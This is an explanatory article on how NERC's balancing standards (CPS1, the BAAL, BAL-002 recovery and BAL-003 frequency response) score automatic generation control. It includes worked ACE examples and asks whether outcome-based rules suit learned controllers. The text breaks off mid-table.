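# How NERC's balancing standards judge automatic generation control, and whether they suit learned controllers

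## What does automatic generation control do, and who regulates it?

Automatic generation control (AGC) is the centralised process that adjusts power plants, batteries and flexible loads every few seconds to keep an area's electricity supply in line with demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the reliability standards that affect AGC in North America. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, decides whether those standards take effect. Both judge the organisation that runs AGC by measured results, in megawatts and hertz, and neither approves the control algorithm.

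### Why frequency falls when demand exceeds supply

An alternating-current grid stores little energy in its wires, so generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. Most generators are heavy rotating machines, and all those on the same Interconnection turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes each of the four Interconnections (Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec) as a single large machine. The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (60 Hz).

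When customers draw more power than the turbines feed in, the missing energy comes out of the spinning mass. The rotors slow down and frequency falls. How fast it falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Suppose they hold enough to supply their full rated power, S megawatts, for H seconds. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so a shortfall of P megawatts makes frequency drop at an initial rate of

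60 × P / (2 × H × S) hertz per second.

With illustrative values of 100,000 MW for S and 4 seconds for H, losing a 1,000 MW plant makes frequency start falling at 0.075 Hz per second. Without intervention, frequency would keep falling until demand matched the remaining supply. Demand drops a little as frequency falls, because motors use less power when they turn more slowly, but the frequency at which supply and demand balance could be so low that the system would collapse first. A surplus of supply pushes frequency up.

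### Three layers of control

Primary frequency response acts first, within seconds, and needs no instruction from a control centre. A governor on each generating unit senses changes in the unit's speed and adjusts its power, much as cruise control does in a car. The inverters that connect batteries and solar plants can imitate this response. NERC gives 5 percent as a typical governor setting, which means that a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 Hz, would prompt a change equal to the unit's full output. A 600 MW unit on that setting adds about 6 MW when frequency drops by 0.03 Hz, if it has capacity to spare and the drop is large enough to trigger the governor. This stops the fall but does not bring frequency back to 60 Hz, because the governor holds the extra output only while the error lasts.

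AGC, which engineers call secondary control, restores the frequency. It sends new instructions every few seconds, but large plants take time to change their output, and NERC assigns secondary control to the period from one to ten minutes after a disturbance. Hydroelectric plants and batteries can respond faster. As the frequency recovers, the governors return to their starting positions and are ready for the next event.

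Dispatch works over minutes to hours. Operators and market software decide which plants run and at what level, and they replace the reserves that the faster layers have used up. AGC adjusts plant output around the levels that dispatch sets.

### The balancing authority and its error

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in an Interconnection, so operators can tell from a low reading that somebody is short of power, but not who. For that reason, each Interconnection consists of one or more metered areas, and in each area one organisation, the balancing authority, keeps supply and demand matched. Texas and Quebec each have a single balancing authority, which only needs to control frequency. The Eastern and Western Interconnections have many, which must also monitor the power that crosses their borders on transmission lines called tie lines.

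The area control error (ACE) combines both concerns in one number:

ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter error

Interchange is the net flow of power across the area's borders, and B is the Frequency Bias Setting, which converts a frequency error into megawatts. Take an authority with a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. It has agreed to send 200 MW to its neighbours, only 180 MW is flowing out, frequency has sagged to 59.98 Hz, and the meters are accurate. Then

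ACE = (180 − 200) − 10 × (−100) × (59.98 − 60.00) − 0 = −20 − 20 = −40 MW.

Power flowing out counts as positive, so a delivery 20 MW below schedule gives −20. B is negative because an area's output should rise when frequency falls. The factor of 10 converts megawatts per 0.1 Hz into megawatts per hertz, so 10B is −1,000. Multiplying that by a frequency error of −0.02 Hz gives +20 MW, the extra power this authority should supply to the Interconnection while frequency is low. The formula subtracts this term because ACE is what the authority delivers minus what it should deliver, here 180 MW minus 220 MW. A negative ACE therefore means too little generation, and a positive one means too much. The formula also subtracts meter error, to remove a known false reading from the total.

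B is negative, but NERC warns that people in the industry often quote bias as a positive number. Anyone who entered +100 in the example above would get an ACE of zero and conclude that an area 40 MW short was in balance. NERC's glossary used to define the setting as a number; NERC's *Project 2022-01 Reporting ACE Definition and Associated Terms* (2024) changed that to "a negative number".

The bias term stops AGC from undoing the work of the governors. Suppose the same authority is back on schedule, exporting 200 MW at 60 Hz, when a 500 MW plant fails in a neighbour's area and frequency drops by 0.02 Hz. Governors in the first area add 20 MW of output, and its exports rise to 220 MW. Its ACE is 20 − 20, or zero, so AGC leaves the extra output alone. Without the bias term, the software would compute a surplus of 20 MW and cut generation when the Interconnection needed it. The same calculation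 gives the neighbour an ACE of about −500 MW, so the authority that lost the plant makes the correction without a central office having to assign it.

That result is exact only if B equals the area's true response to frequency, which in practice it only approximates. Early research by Cohn, which NERC cites, found that a bias somewhat too large does less harm than one too small. In *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, FERC later approved BAL-003-1, which brings bias settings closer to each authority's actual response.

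An area can also be short of power while the Interconnection as a whole has too much. In an example from NERC, an authority with a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz is buying 300 MW but taking in 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −10 + 5, or −5 MW. Raising generation would bring the area into balance but push an already high frequency higher. NERC lets compliance with its control performance standards determine when, or whether, to correct such an error. The main standard, CPS1, scores over a rolling 12 months whether an authority's ACE helped or hurt frequency. An AGC algorithm that always drove ACE to zero as fast as possible would therefore do more than the rules require, and would wear out machinery by doing so.

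For compliance, balancing authorities compute a version of area control error (ACE) that NERC calls Reporting ACE. In the Western Interconnection, it includes an extra term that slowly corrects time error, the drift of clocks that keep time by counting grid cycles. FERC (2024) approved revised definitions that let other Interconnections adopt a similar correction.

### One cycle of AGC

A cycle begins when the control centre's data system polls meters in the field for frequency, generator output and tie-line flow, typically every two to six seconds. It polls them in sequence, so the readings are not simultaneous, but NERC considers them good enough for control. The software then computes ACE from the formula above.

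Practice varies from here on between control centres. The textbook version, with illustrative numbers, runs as follows.

The software first filters ACE. Demand changes from second to second, and many of the swings cancel within a minute, so a turbine that followed every swing would wear out its valves needlessly. A simple filter moves its output a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading. If the fraction is one quarter and ACE suddenly drops from 0 to −40 MW and stays there, the filter's output is −10 MW in the first cycle, −17.5 MW in the second and about −23 MW in the third.

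A proportional-integral rule then converts filtered ACE into a total correction for the area:

correction = −(Kp × filtered ACE + Ki × filtered ACE accumulated over time)

The minus sign turns a shortage into an order to raise output. Kp and Ki are gains, fixed numbers that engineers tune for each area. The proportional part responds to the present error. The integral part grows while the error persists, which removes the error that a proportional response alone would leave. With Kp at 0.4, Ki at 0.01 per second and a four-second cycle, the controller calls for 4.4 MW in the first cycle. If ACE stayed at −40 MW, the proportional part would level off at 16 MW while the integral part kept adding 1.6 MW per cycle.

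The software then divides the correction among the units that have agreed to take part, usually by fixed shares, within the limits of how fast and how far each can change its output. Suppose a gas plant takes 60 percent of the correction and a hydroelectric plant takes 40 percent, and dispatch has placed them at 300 MW and 120 MW. The gas plant receives a set point of 302.6 MW and the hydroelectric plant receives one of 121.8 MW. Some systems send set points, and others send pulses that mean "raise" or "lower". The plants adjust their output, which changes the tie-line flows, and the next scan measures the result.

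A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, could replace any step in this chain except the calculation of Reporting ACE, because NERC's glossary fixes that formula. A forecasting model could replace the filter, so that AGC responds to the ACE likely in five minutes. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, could replace the proportional-integral rule or the allocation, or map telemetry directly to set points. Researchers have built learned designs for AGC.

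The fixed formula leaves a learned controller some freedom. NERC explains that an authority may steer by a "control ACE" that differs from the one it reports. Outside the West, for example, it may do this to pay back energy it has accumulated from its neighbours. A learned controller could likewise use its own internal target, though the standards would still score Reporting ACE.

NERC has also broadened its definition of AGC. The older definition was equipment that adjusts generation to hold an interchange schedule plus frequency bias. When NERC (2016) asked FERC to approve the standard BAL-005-1, it proposed to define AGC as a process that adjusts demand or resources to help keep Reporting ACE within the bounds of the applicable standards. It wanted to avoid favouring any type of resource and to leave authorities flexibility in how they controlled ACE. A neural network fits the newer definition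 as easily as a proportional-integral rule does.

### Who makes the rules

NERC's mandatory standards have their legal basis in section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress enacted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Under that section, FERC certifies an Electric Reliability Organization to write and enforce the standards, and it certified NERC in July 2006. The statute applies to the bulk-power system, which the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section defines to include the control systems needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, but not local distribution. AGC is plainly such a control system, so the people who wrote and approved the standards seem to have chosen to measure its results and leave its algorithm alone, without being forced to by the statutory definition.

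A NERC drafting team writes each standard and takes comments. Stakeholders, including the companies that will have to comply, must then approve it before NERC's board adopts it and files it with FERC. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) notes that the law requires NERC to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators while still giving stakeholders fair representation. FERC may approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". The U.S. Code requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise when making that finding. FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or modified standard. Once a standard is in force, NERC enforces it with the help of six regional entities, and FERC can enforce it independently. FERC's authority ends at the U.S. border, and Canadian authorities make their own decisions about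 NERC's standards.

Under this procedure, NERC filed the current balancing standard, BAL-001-2, in April 2014, and FERC (2015) approved it a year later, after comments from utilities, grid operators, power marketers and an association of steel manufacturers. The standard requires a balancing authority to meet CPS1 and not to exceed the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and its attachments give the formulas for both. NERC asked for a year's delay before the standard took effect so that authorities could adjust their software to calculate the new limit. Both requirements apply to the ACE that results from control, and neither requires an authority to submit its control software for review.

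### Three ways to regulate a controller

A regulator that worries about a controller can approve its design, measure its results, or set rules for how the operator manages it.

Under design approval, a regulator or outside reviewer must accept the design before anyone may use the system. They would examine the filter, gains and allocation logic of a conventional AGC system, or the architecture, training data and tests of a neural network.

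A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means to the regulated party. CPS1 and the BAAL are performance standards.

A process requirement makes the operator establish and follow a procedure for finding and correcting problems, without prescribing the design or the result. Under BAL-005-1, each balancing authority in an Interconnection that has several must run a process to identify and reduce errors in the data used to calculate Reporting ACE. The standard also specifies some of the equipment, including a design scan rate of no more than six seconds and frequency meters accurate to 0.001 Hz. These equipment rules limit the design, but NERC did not also require advance approval of the whole system.

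For a proportional-integral rule, the choice between judging results and reviewing internal logic may matter little, because an engineer can predict fairly well how the loop will behave from two gains and a filter constant. A trained network may have many thousands of parameters, and reading them reveals very little about what it will do. This favours judging results, because a score can be calculated without understanding the controller. But a year of good scores covers only the conditions that arose in that year, and a network can behave quite differently in conditions unlike its training data. The question is whether NERC's outcome measures still suit learned controllers better than a review of their internal logic would.

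## How do CPS1 and the ACE limit score a balancing authority?

The two tests in BAL-001-2, CPS1 and the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL), both use ACE, frequency and the authority's Frequency Bias Setting, B. CPS1 averages the combined effect of ACE and frequency error over 12 months, while the BAAL caps ACE more tightly as frequency moves away from schedule.

### The two requirements

NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* gives its purpose as controlling Interconnection frequency within defined limits. Requirement R1 obliges an authority to operate so that its CPS1 is at least 100 percent over the preceding 12 calendar months, and the evaluation takes place every month. Under requirement R2, the one-minute average of Reporting ACE may not exceed the BAAL for more than 30 consecutive clock-minutes. NERC rates the risk of violating either one as medium and grades each violation by its size:

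| Severity | CPS1 over 12 months | Consecutive minutes beyond the BAAL |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95 to just under 100 percent | More than 30, up to 45 |
| Moderate | 90 to just under 95 percent | More than 45, up to 60 |
| High | 85 to just under 90 percent | More than 60, up to 75 |
| Severe | Below 85 percent | More than 75 |

An authority uses dated calculations, system logs or similar records to show compliance. It must keep the underlying data for the current year and the three previous calendar years, at the same rate it used to calculate ACE. Enforcement staff can then recompute both measures during an audit or a spot check. The standard does not require records of how the control software produced its instructions.

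The standard adjusts for authorities that share control. Members of a Regulation Reserve Sharing Group pool the reserves they use for second-to-second control. While their agreement is active, R1 applies to the group, but R2 still applies to each authority separately. When one authority takes over control for another, which is called overlap regulation service, only the provider is evaluated, and it adds the other area's figures to its own.

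The version in force is still BAL-001-2, which took effect on 1 July 2016, according to a petition NERC filed with FERC that year. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*, a Canadian regulator's list with entries as recent as August 2026, lists no successor. FERC approved revised Reporting ACE definitions in April 2024, and they took effect in July 2025 under the schedule it accepted. They did not alter the tests, since NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2023) for the revision proposed no changes to the standards that use the terms.

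### How CPS1 scores a minute

For each clock-minute, the authority averages its ACE readings and its frequency readings and calculates a compliance factor:

minute factor = (average ACE ÷ (−10 × B)) × average frequency error

Since B is negative, −10 × B is a positive number of megawatts per hertz. Dividing ACE by it gives a value in hertz, which puts large and small authorities on the same scale. The factor is positive when ACE and frequency error have the same sign. This means the authority is making the frequency error worse, either by being short of power while frequency is low or by having a surplus while frequency is high. The factor is negative when the signs differ, which means the authority is helping to correct the error.

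Two further steps turn factors into a score:

CF = average factor ÷ (epsilon 1)²

CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100 percent

Epsilon 1 is the Interconnection's target bound on one-minute frequency error. The standard applies these steps only to the 12-month average, but NERC also applies them to single minutes in its 2021 reference document, which makes it easy to compare one minute with another.

Take an authority in the Eastern Interconnection with a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, so that −10 × B is 1,000 MW per hertz. For one minute its ACE averages −50 MW while frequency averages 59.98 Hz, an error of −0.02 Hz. The factor is

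(−50 ÷ 1,000) × (−0.02) = 0.001 Hz².

Epsilon 1 in the East is 0.018 Hz, and its square is 0.000324 Hz². CF is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.000324, or about 3.09, and the CPS1 score for that minute is (2 − 3.09) × 100, or about −109 percent.

Now suppose frequency had averaged 60.02 Hz and the authority had been short by the same 50 MW. The factor would be −0.001 Hz², CF would be −3.09, and the minute would score about 509 percent. The score would be high because the Interconnection had too much power, so the authority helped bring frequency back towards schedule by drawing 50 MW more than its share.

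A minute scores exactly 200 percent if either ACE or the frequency error is zero. An authority that always held ACE at zero would therefore score 200 percent for the year. An authority could score higher only if its ACE tended to have the opposite sign from the frequency error. In the low-frequency minute above, the authority would have scored 100 percent with an ACE of about −16 MW.

CPS1 thus measures how much an error hurt frequency, which depends on the size of the error combined with what other authorities were doing at the time. This complicates comparisons between controllers, because two that produced the same ACE, minute for minute, could get very different scores in different years if neighbouring authorities had moved frequency differently. An authority whose CPS1 rose after it replaced its AGC software would need to check the ACE and frequency records before crediting the software.

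NERC advises operators to keep generation slightly ahead of load. An authority that does this will score well over the long run, because frequency tends to be low while demand is rising and high while it is falling. A controller trained to maximise CPS1 could learn to do the same from historical data.

### From minutes to twelve months

The standard has the authority calculate the annual figure in stages. The authority averages the minute factors in each hour, normally 60 of them, and then averages each hour of the day across the month. It combines those 24 averages into a monthly factor, and the last 12 monthly factors into an annual one. From the second stage on, it weights each figure by the number of valid minutes behind it, so the annual factor equals the plain average of all valid minute factors in the 12 months, of which there can be up to 525,600 in a 365-day year.

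The average includes so many minutes that one hardly affects it. If an authority that otherwise averaged 160 percent spent a full hour at −109 percent, its annual score would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points. The BAAL partly makes up for the average's insensitivity to a bad hour.

### Where epsilon 1 comes from

The constant determines how strict CPS1 is, and NERC derived it from the grid's past behaviour. When the industry adopted CPS1 in the 1990s, NERC's Operating Committee had directed that frequency should not become more variable than it had been. NERC explains that engineers measured frequency error over many averaging periods and calculated the root-mean-square (RMS) for each. This is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For ten-minute averages in the East, the RMS error was 0.0057 Hz.

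They then converted the ten-minute RMS of 0.0057 Hz to a one-minute value. If the errors in successive minutes are independent, averaging ten of them divides the RMS by the square root of 10, about 3.16. Multiplying 0.0057 Hz by 3.16 gives 0.018 Hz, the epsilon 1 for the Eastern Interconnection. NERC used the same technique for the Western and Texas Interconnections.

The actual one-minute error in the East was only about 0.010 Hz. NERC notes that if engineers had chosen that as the target, half the eastern authorities would have been out of compliance on the day the standard took effect. The engineers chose values about 1.6 times the historic error, so a typical authority scores about 160 percent. If every authority in an Interconnection scored exactly 100 percent, frequency would be noticeably less steady than it was when the engineers measured it. NERC's Resources Subcommittee monitors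 frequency and can adjust the constants if performance declines.

The constants also set the frequency trigger limits on which the BAAL depends. These lie three times epsilon 1 above and below scheduled frequency:

| Interconnection | Epsilon 1 (Hz) | Lower trigger limit (Hz) | Upper trigger limit (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.018 | 59.946 | 60.054 |
| Western | 0.0228 | 59.9316 | 60.0684 |
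| ERCOT (Texas) | 0.030 | 59.910 | 60.090 |
| Quebec | 0.021 | 59.937 | 60.063 |

### Why passing scores protect the whole Interconnection

CPS1 scores each authority separately, but compliance by all of them limits the frequency error of the whole Interconnection. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Standard Background Document* (2012) states that if every authority complies with CPS1, the RMS frequency error will be less than epsilon 1, which can be proved in a few lines.

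ΔF is the frequency error, which all authorities in an Interconnection share. Wi is −10 × Bi, the bias of authority i expressed as a positive number of megawatts per hertz, and W is the sum of Wi over all n authorities.

Begin by adding up everyone's ACE. Power that leaves one area enters another, so actual interchange adds up to zero across the Interconnection. Scheduled interchange does too, because every scheduled export is somebody else's scheduled import. If the meters are accurate, only the frequency terms remain:

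ACE1 + ACE2 + … + ACEn = W × ΔF

The minute factor of authority i is (ACEi ÷ Wi) × ΔF. Multiply each factor by that authority's share of the total bias, Wi ÷ W, and add them up. Each Wi cancels, which leaves

(ACE1 + ACE2 + … + ACEn) × ΔF ÷ W = (W × ΔF) × ΔF ÷ W = ΔF².

In every minute, the bias-weighted average of the authorities' factors equals the square of the frequency error. Averaged over 12 months, this means the weighted average of their annual factors equals the square of the RMS frequency error. An authority passes CPS1 when its annual factor is at most epsilon 1 squared. If every authority passes, the weighted average is also at most epsilon 1 squared, so the RMS frequency error is at most epsilon 1.

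Suppose an Interconnection has two authorities, with W1 at 1,000 and W2 at 3,000 MW per hertz, and frequency is 0.02 Hz low for one minute. Their ACEs must add up to 4,000 × (−0.02), or −80 MW. If the smaller authority has an ACE of −50 MW, the larger one has −30 MW. Their factors are 0.001 and 0.0002 Hz². Weighted by one quarter and three quarters, the factors add up to 0.00025 + 0.00015 = 0.0004 Hz², which is the square of the 0.02 Hz frequency error. The smaller authority has a quarter of the bias but accounts for most of the ACE, so its factor is five times as large.

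The same identity determines the average score. The bias-weighted average of everyone's CPS1 is

(2 − (RMS frequency error ÷ epsilon 1)²) × 100 percent,

which depends on frequency alone. If epsilon 1 is 1.6 times the actual RMS error, the average works out at 161 percent, in line with the typical score that NERC reports. A learned controller that raised one authority's CPS1 without making frequency any steadier would therefore lower the weighted average of the others. It could do so by changing when its errors occur, so that they coincide less often with frequency errors in the same direction.

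The RMS error can also stay within epsilon 1 when some authorities fail. For example, an authority with a tenth of the total bias could score only 50 percent if the rest averaged about 106 percent. But if the RMS error exceeds epsilon 1 over a year, at least one authority must have failed.

### What the proof assumes

The first line of the proof, in which interchange cancels, depends on accounting rules. NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* (2013), a draft that went to ballot that July, sets four principles for any acceptable version of the formula in its definition of Reporting ACE. Every part of the Interconnection must belong to one area or another. Net schedules must sum to zero across all areas at all times, and so must actual interchange. Every authority must use the same scheduled frequency, and there must be no metering or computational errors, apart from known ones that the formula corrects.

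These conditions can fail even when every area controls its generation well. If an exporter enters a 100 MW sale into its schedule and the buyer forgets to enter the purchase, the schedules no longer cancel. The buyer's schedule shows 0 MW instead of −100 MW, so its ACE is 100 MW too low, and the sum of ACEs no longer matches the frequency error. A controller that acted on this incorrect ACE would add generation that the area did not need.

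ACE diversity interchange creates a related problem. Authorities that use it offset one area's surplus against another's shortage, so neither has to adjust its plants' output as much. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) records a concern that some participants might leave the offset out of their Reporting ACE. Suppose one area has an ACE of +30 MW, its neighbour has −20 MW, and they offset 20 MW. If both include the offset, they report +10 and 0 MW, and the total is still +10 MW. If only the neighbour includes it, they report +30 and 0 MW, and the total is 20 MW too high.

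In the Western Interconnection, the identity is close but not exact, because the extra term that corrects time error does not cancel when the authorities' ACEs are added. Under the 2013 formula, which spreads the correction over three hours, each second of accumulated time error shifts the frequency at which western ACEs add up to zero by roughly 0.006 Hz.

Extending the identity from one minute to 12 months adds the assumption that each authority's share of the total bias stays constant. That share can change because authorities recalculate their bias settings and NERC lets them use a bias that varies with operating conditions. Authorities also lose data in different minutes. The annual result is therefore an approximation.

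Even with perfect data, the proof covers only one-minute averages. NERC warns that CPS1 does not ensure that frequency stays within bounds over longer or shorter periods. The square-root rule behind epsilon 1 relies on errors being random. When many authorities err in the same direction at once, for instance when large interchange schedules change on the hour, ten-minute errors can be larger than the one-minute target implies.

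### The ACE limit

The BAAL replaced CPS2, a fixed megawatt limit that took no account of frequency. The formula for the new limit is

BAAL = −10 × B × (trigger limit − scheduled frequency)² ÷ (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

When frequency is low, the formula uses the lower trigger limit and gives a negative number, which is the largest shortage the authority may run. When frequency is high, it uses the upper trigger limit and gives the largest surplus allowed. An authority with a large surplus while frequency is low faces no limit, because its surplus helps raise frequency. Neither limit applies when frequency is exactly on schedule.

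For the eastern authority with a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, the trigger limits are 0.054 Hz from schedule. The top of the fraction is 1,000 × 0.054², or 2.916, and dividing by the frequency error gives the limit. The last column shows what CPS1 would be for a minute in which the authority's ACE was −50 MW:

| Frequency (Hz) | Frequency error (Hz) | Low ACE limit (MW) | CPS1 for a minute at −50 MW |
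|---|---|---|---|
| 59.995 | −0.005 | −583 | 123 percent |
| 59.990 | −0.010 | −292 | 46 percent |
| 59.980 | −0.020 | −146 | −109 percent |
| 59.970 | −0.030 | −97 | −263 percent |
| 59.946 | −0.054 | −54 | −633 percent |
| 59.940 | −0.060 | −49 | −726 percent |

Doubling the frequency error halves the limit. A 50 MW shortage is well within the limit at 59.99 Hz but just outside it at 59.94 Hz. Above 60 Hz, the limits are the same size with the opposite sign, so at 60.02 Hz this authority could run a surplus of up to 146 MW.

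These figures differ from the table in NERC's 2021 reference document, where all the low-frequency limits are a third too small in magnitude. For an authority ten times as large as the one here, the table lists a limit of −360 MW at 59.946 Hz, but the formula in the standard gives −540 MW. The table's high-frequency limits are correct.

The two tests are versions of the same calculation. If ACE is exactly at the BAAL, the minute factor equals the square of three times epsilon 1. CF is then 9, and CPS1 for that minute is (2 − 9) × 100, or −700 percent. A minute breaks the ACE limit exactly when it scores below −700 percent, as the last row of the table does. At any given frequency, the limit is nine times the ACE that gives a CPS1 of 100 percent.

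### If frequency passes a trigger limit, somebody is over the ACE limit

NERC states that when all balancing authorities are within their BAALs, frequency will be within the trigger limits. This follows from the same sum of ACEs.

Write T for three times epsilon 1, the distance from scheduled frequency to a trigger limit. Suppose frequency is low by D hertz and every authority is inside its BAAL. The shortage of authority i is then at most Wi × T² ÷ D. Added over all authorities, the total shortage is at most W × T² ÷ D. But the ACEs must add up to W × ΔF, so the total shortage is exactly W × D. Hence

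W × D ≤ W × T² ÷ D,

which simplifies to D² ≤ T². If every authority is inside its limit, then, frequency cannot have fallen by more than T. If it has, at least one authority must be outside. The argument for high frequency is the same with the signs reversed.

Suppose frequency in the East falls to 59.94 Hz, which is 0.006 Hz below the lower trigger limit. For every 1,000 MW per hertz of bias, the authorities are then short by an average of 60 MW, but each is allowed to be short by only about 49 MW, so at least one must be outside its limit. An operator can compare each authority's ACE with its BAAL to see which authorities are outside their limits and should act.

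The converse does not hold, because an authority can be outside its BAAL while frequency is well inside the trigger limits if others are making up for its shortage. Like the proof for CPS1, this one assumes consistent schedules and accurate meters. It needs no assumption about bias shares over a year because it covers a single moment.

### The 30-minute clock and missing data

A balancing authority violates R2 only when its ACE stays over the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. Frequency can therefore remain beyond a trigger limit for more than 30 minutes without any authority violating R2, if different authorities take turns exceeding their ACE limits.

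The limit changes with frequency, so an authority can cross it without any change in its own output. Suppose the eastern authority has a steady ACE of −120 MW. At 59.98 Hz its limit is −146 MW, so its ACE is within the limit. If a plant fails elsewhere and frequency drops to 59.97 Hz, the limit becomes −97 MW and the authority's time outside the limit starts to count. The authority can get back within the limit by raising output by slightly more than 23 MW. Its neighbours can also bring it back by raising frequency above about 59.976 Hz, where −120 MW is within the limit again. A controller designed to meet this limit therefore needs to respond to frequency as well as to ACE.

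Because telemetry sometimes fails, the standard has a balancing authority include a minute in its CPS1 average only if at least half of the ACE readings and at least half of the frequency readings in that minute are valid. With one reading every six seconds, that means at least five valid readings out of ten for each.

For the BAAL, a minute counts only if at least half of its frequency readings are valid. Otherwise, the authority excludes the minute and resets the 30-minute clock to zero. If an authority is over its limit for 25 minutes, loses its frequency data for one minute, and is then over the limit for another 24, it has spent at least 49 minutes beyond its BAAL without a violation, because neither run exceeds 30 minutes. With complete data and the same ACE, it could have had a 50-minute run and a violation of moderate severity.

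Leaving out minutes without data is reasonable, because averaging them would mean inventing numbers. Resetting the clock is more generous, since the drafters could have paused it instead. Neither test scores a minute when a controller's inputs are missing, though the controller may behave at its worst then. Any imbalance that lasts will still show up once readings return, and an auditor should be able to see the gap in the stored data.

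### Texas and Quebec

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the only balancing authority in its Interconnection, and both tests become much simpler there. Its links to other Interconnections are asynchronous ties, which the standard lets an authority leave out of both actual and scheduled interchange. If ERCOT does so, and its meters are accurate, the interchange part of the formula vanishes:

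ACE = −10 × B × frequency error

Dividing ACE by −10 × B gives back the frequency error, so each minute factor is simply the frequency error squared. CPS1 becomes

(2 − (RMS frequency error ÷ 0.030)²) × 100 percent.

ERCOT passes CPS1 if its RMS frequency error over 12 months is no more than 0.030 Hz. An RMS error of 0.015 Hz would give it a score of 175 percent. It cannot score above 200 percent in any minute because it is the only balancing authority in its interconnection, so its ACE always has the same sign as the frequency error.

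The same substitution works for the BAAL, and B cancels out of both tests. ERCOT's ACE exceeds the limit exactly when the frequency error exceeds 0.09 Hz, so R2 forbids frequency from staying below 59.91 Hz or above 60.09 Hz for more than 30 consecutive minutes. Quebec also has a single authority and is subject to the same tests, but its epsilon 1 is 0.021 Hz and its trigger limits are 0.063 Hz from schedule.

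A new controller's score is therefore easiest to interpret in a single-authority Interconnection, where no neighbour can affect it and it can rise only if frequency becomes steadier. Governors and dispatch still influence frequency, however, and the score does not separate their effects from those of AGC. Texas has addressed governors through a regional standard that applies to generator owners and operators as well as to the balancing authority. Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3* traces that standard to a FERC directive issued after ERCOT received a waiver from CPS2.

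### Recovery after a large loss of supply

CPS1 and the BAAL both depend on frequency, and a large Interconnection can lose a sizeable plant with little change in frequency. Suppose the eastern authority's largest plant, running at 150 MW, trips while ACE is zero, and frequency falls by 0.005 Hz. ACE drops to about −150 MW. At that frequency the BAAL is −583 MW, so the authority could leave the shortage uncorrected for hours without breaking R2, while its neighbours supplied the missing power.

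Another standard, BAL-002, closes this gap with a fixed deadline. Under NERC's *BAL-002-2*, whose recovery rule continues in the current version, an authority that suddenly loses a large amount of supply must bring its ACE back within 15 minutes. ACE must return to at least zero, or to at least its value before the loss if that was negative. For example, an authority that was at −30 MW before losing 600 MW must recover from −630 to −30 MW. If it loses another 100 MW during the 15 minutes, the target drops to −130 MW.

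The duty covers losses up to the authority's most severe single contingency, the largest loss that one event could cause. The authority must have a process for determining the size of that loss and must prepare to have at least as much contingency reserve, which is capacity it can call on after such a loss. It must restore any reserve it uses within 90 minutes of the end of the recovery period. Authorities may share reserves in a group, which then carries the obligation.

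The severity of a violation depends on how much of the required recovery the authority achieved in time. Achieving at least 90 percent but not all of it is a lower-severity violation, and achieving less than 70 percent is a severe one. BAL-002 sets a results requirement for recovery and a process requirement for reserves. It uses the same Reporting ACE as the other tests, so a controller that slowed recovery could put its authority in violation even if frequency had barely moved.

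The deadline does not apply when several losses together exceed the most severe single contingency. It also does not apply when an authority in a declared energy emergency has drawn its contingency reserve below that level under its emergency plan. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015) argues that a fixed recovery time is too simple for very large events, in which many parties have to react at once. For those events it relies on several standards together, including the BAAL with its 30-minute period.

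The version in force is BAL-002-3, which FERC accepted in September 2018. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board also lists it, with no successor. The main change is that authorities that miss the deadline because of an energy emergency must now notify their reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the wider area, and give it a recovery plan with a target time. NERC kept the severity levels unchanged when it asked FERC to approve the new version.

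NERC's *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted in January 2020, covers 245 reportable losses in the Eastern, Western and Texas Interconnections between January 2018 and September 2019. The authorities and groups recovered ACE within the 15-minute deadline in every case. They submitted the data voluntarily, so the figures are weaker evidence than a complete audit.

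Another 17 losses exceeded the most severe single contingency, so they were exempt from the deadline. ACE still recovered within 15 minutes in ten of them. The other seven all came from one small authority that had generators but no customers. Several of its units had tripped within a minute of each other. The authority had no demand to reduce, and the scheduling rules did not let it cancel its exports immediately, so its ACE stayed negative until the schedules changed.

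## What does BAL-003 measure, and how much of it depends on AGC?

BAL-003-2 measures how much extra power an area delivers in the first minute after frequency drops. Governors, inverters and loads supply most of it, because AGC has barely begun to move plants by then. AGC still matters because the measured response determines the bias setting that AGC uses, and because AGC can cancel the response soon after the governors deliver it.

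### From a design loss to an authority's share

For each Interconnection, NERC chooses a design loss, the largest sudden loss of supply that the grid should survive without automatic relays disconnecting customers. It also sets a maximum frequency drop for that loss. NERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting*, the text of BAL-003-2, combines them in one formula:

Interconnection obligation = (design loss − credit for loads) ÷ (10 × maximum frequency drop)

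The result is in MW per 0.1 Hz, and NERC writes it as a negative number, as it does the Frequency Bias Setting. The credit applies only in Texas, where some large customers let relays disconnect them when frequency drops. The table's formula column uses the inputs printed in the standard. The last column gives the obligations for December 2024 to November 2025, from NERC's *BAL-003-2 Frequency Response Obligation Allocation and Minimum Frequency Bias Settings* (2024).

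| Interconnection | Design loss (MW) | Credit for loads (MW) | Maximum drop (Hz) | Formula result | 2025 obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 3,209 | none | 0.420 | −764 | −923 |
| Western | 2,850 | none | 0.280 | −1,018 | −1,042 |
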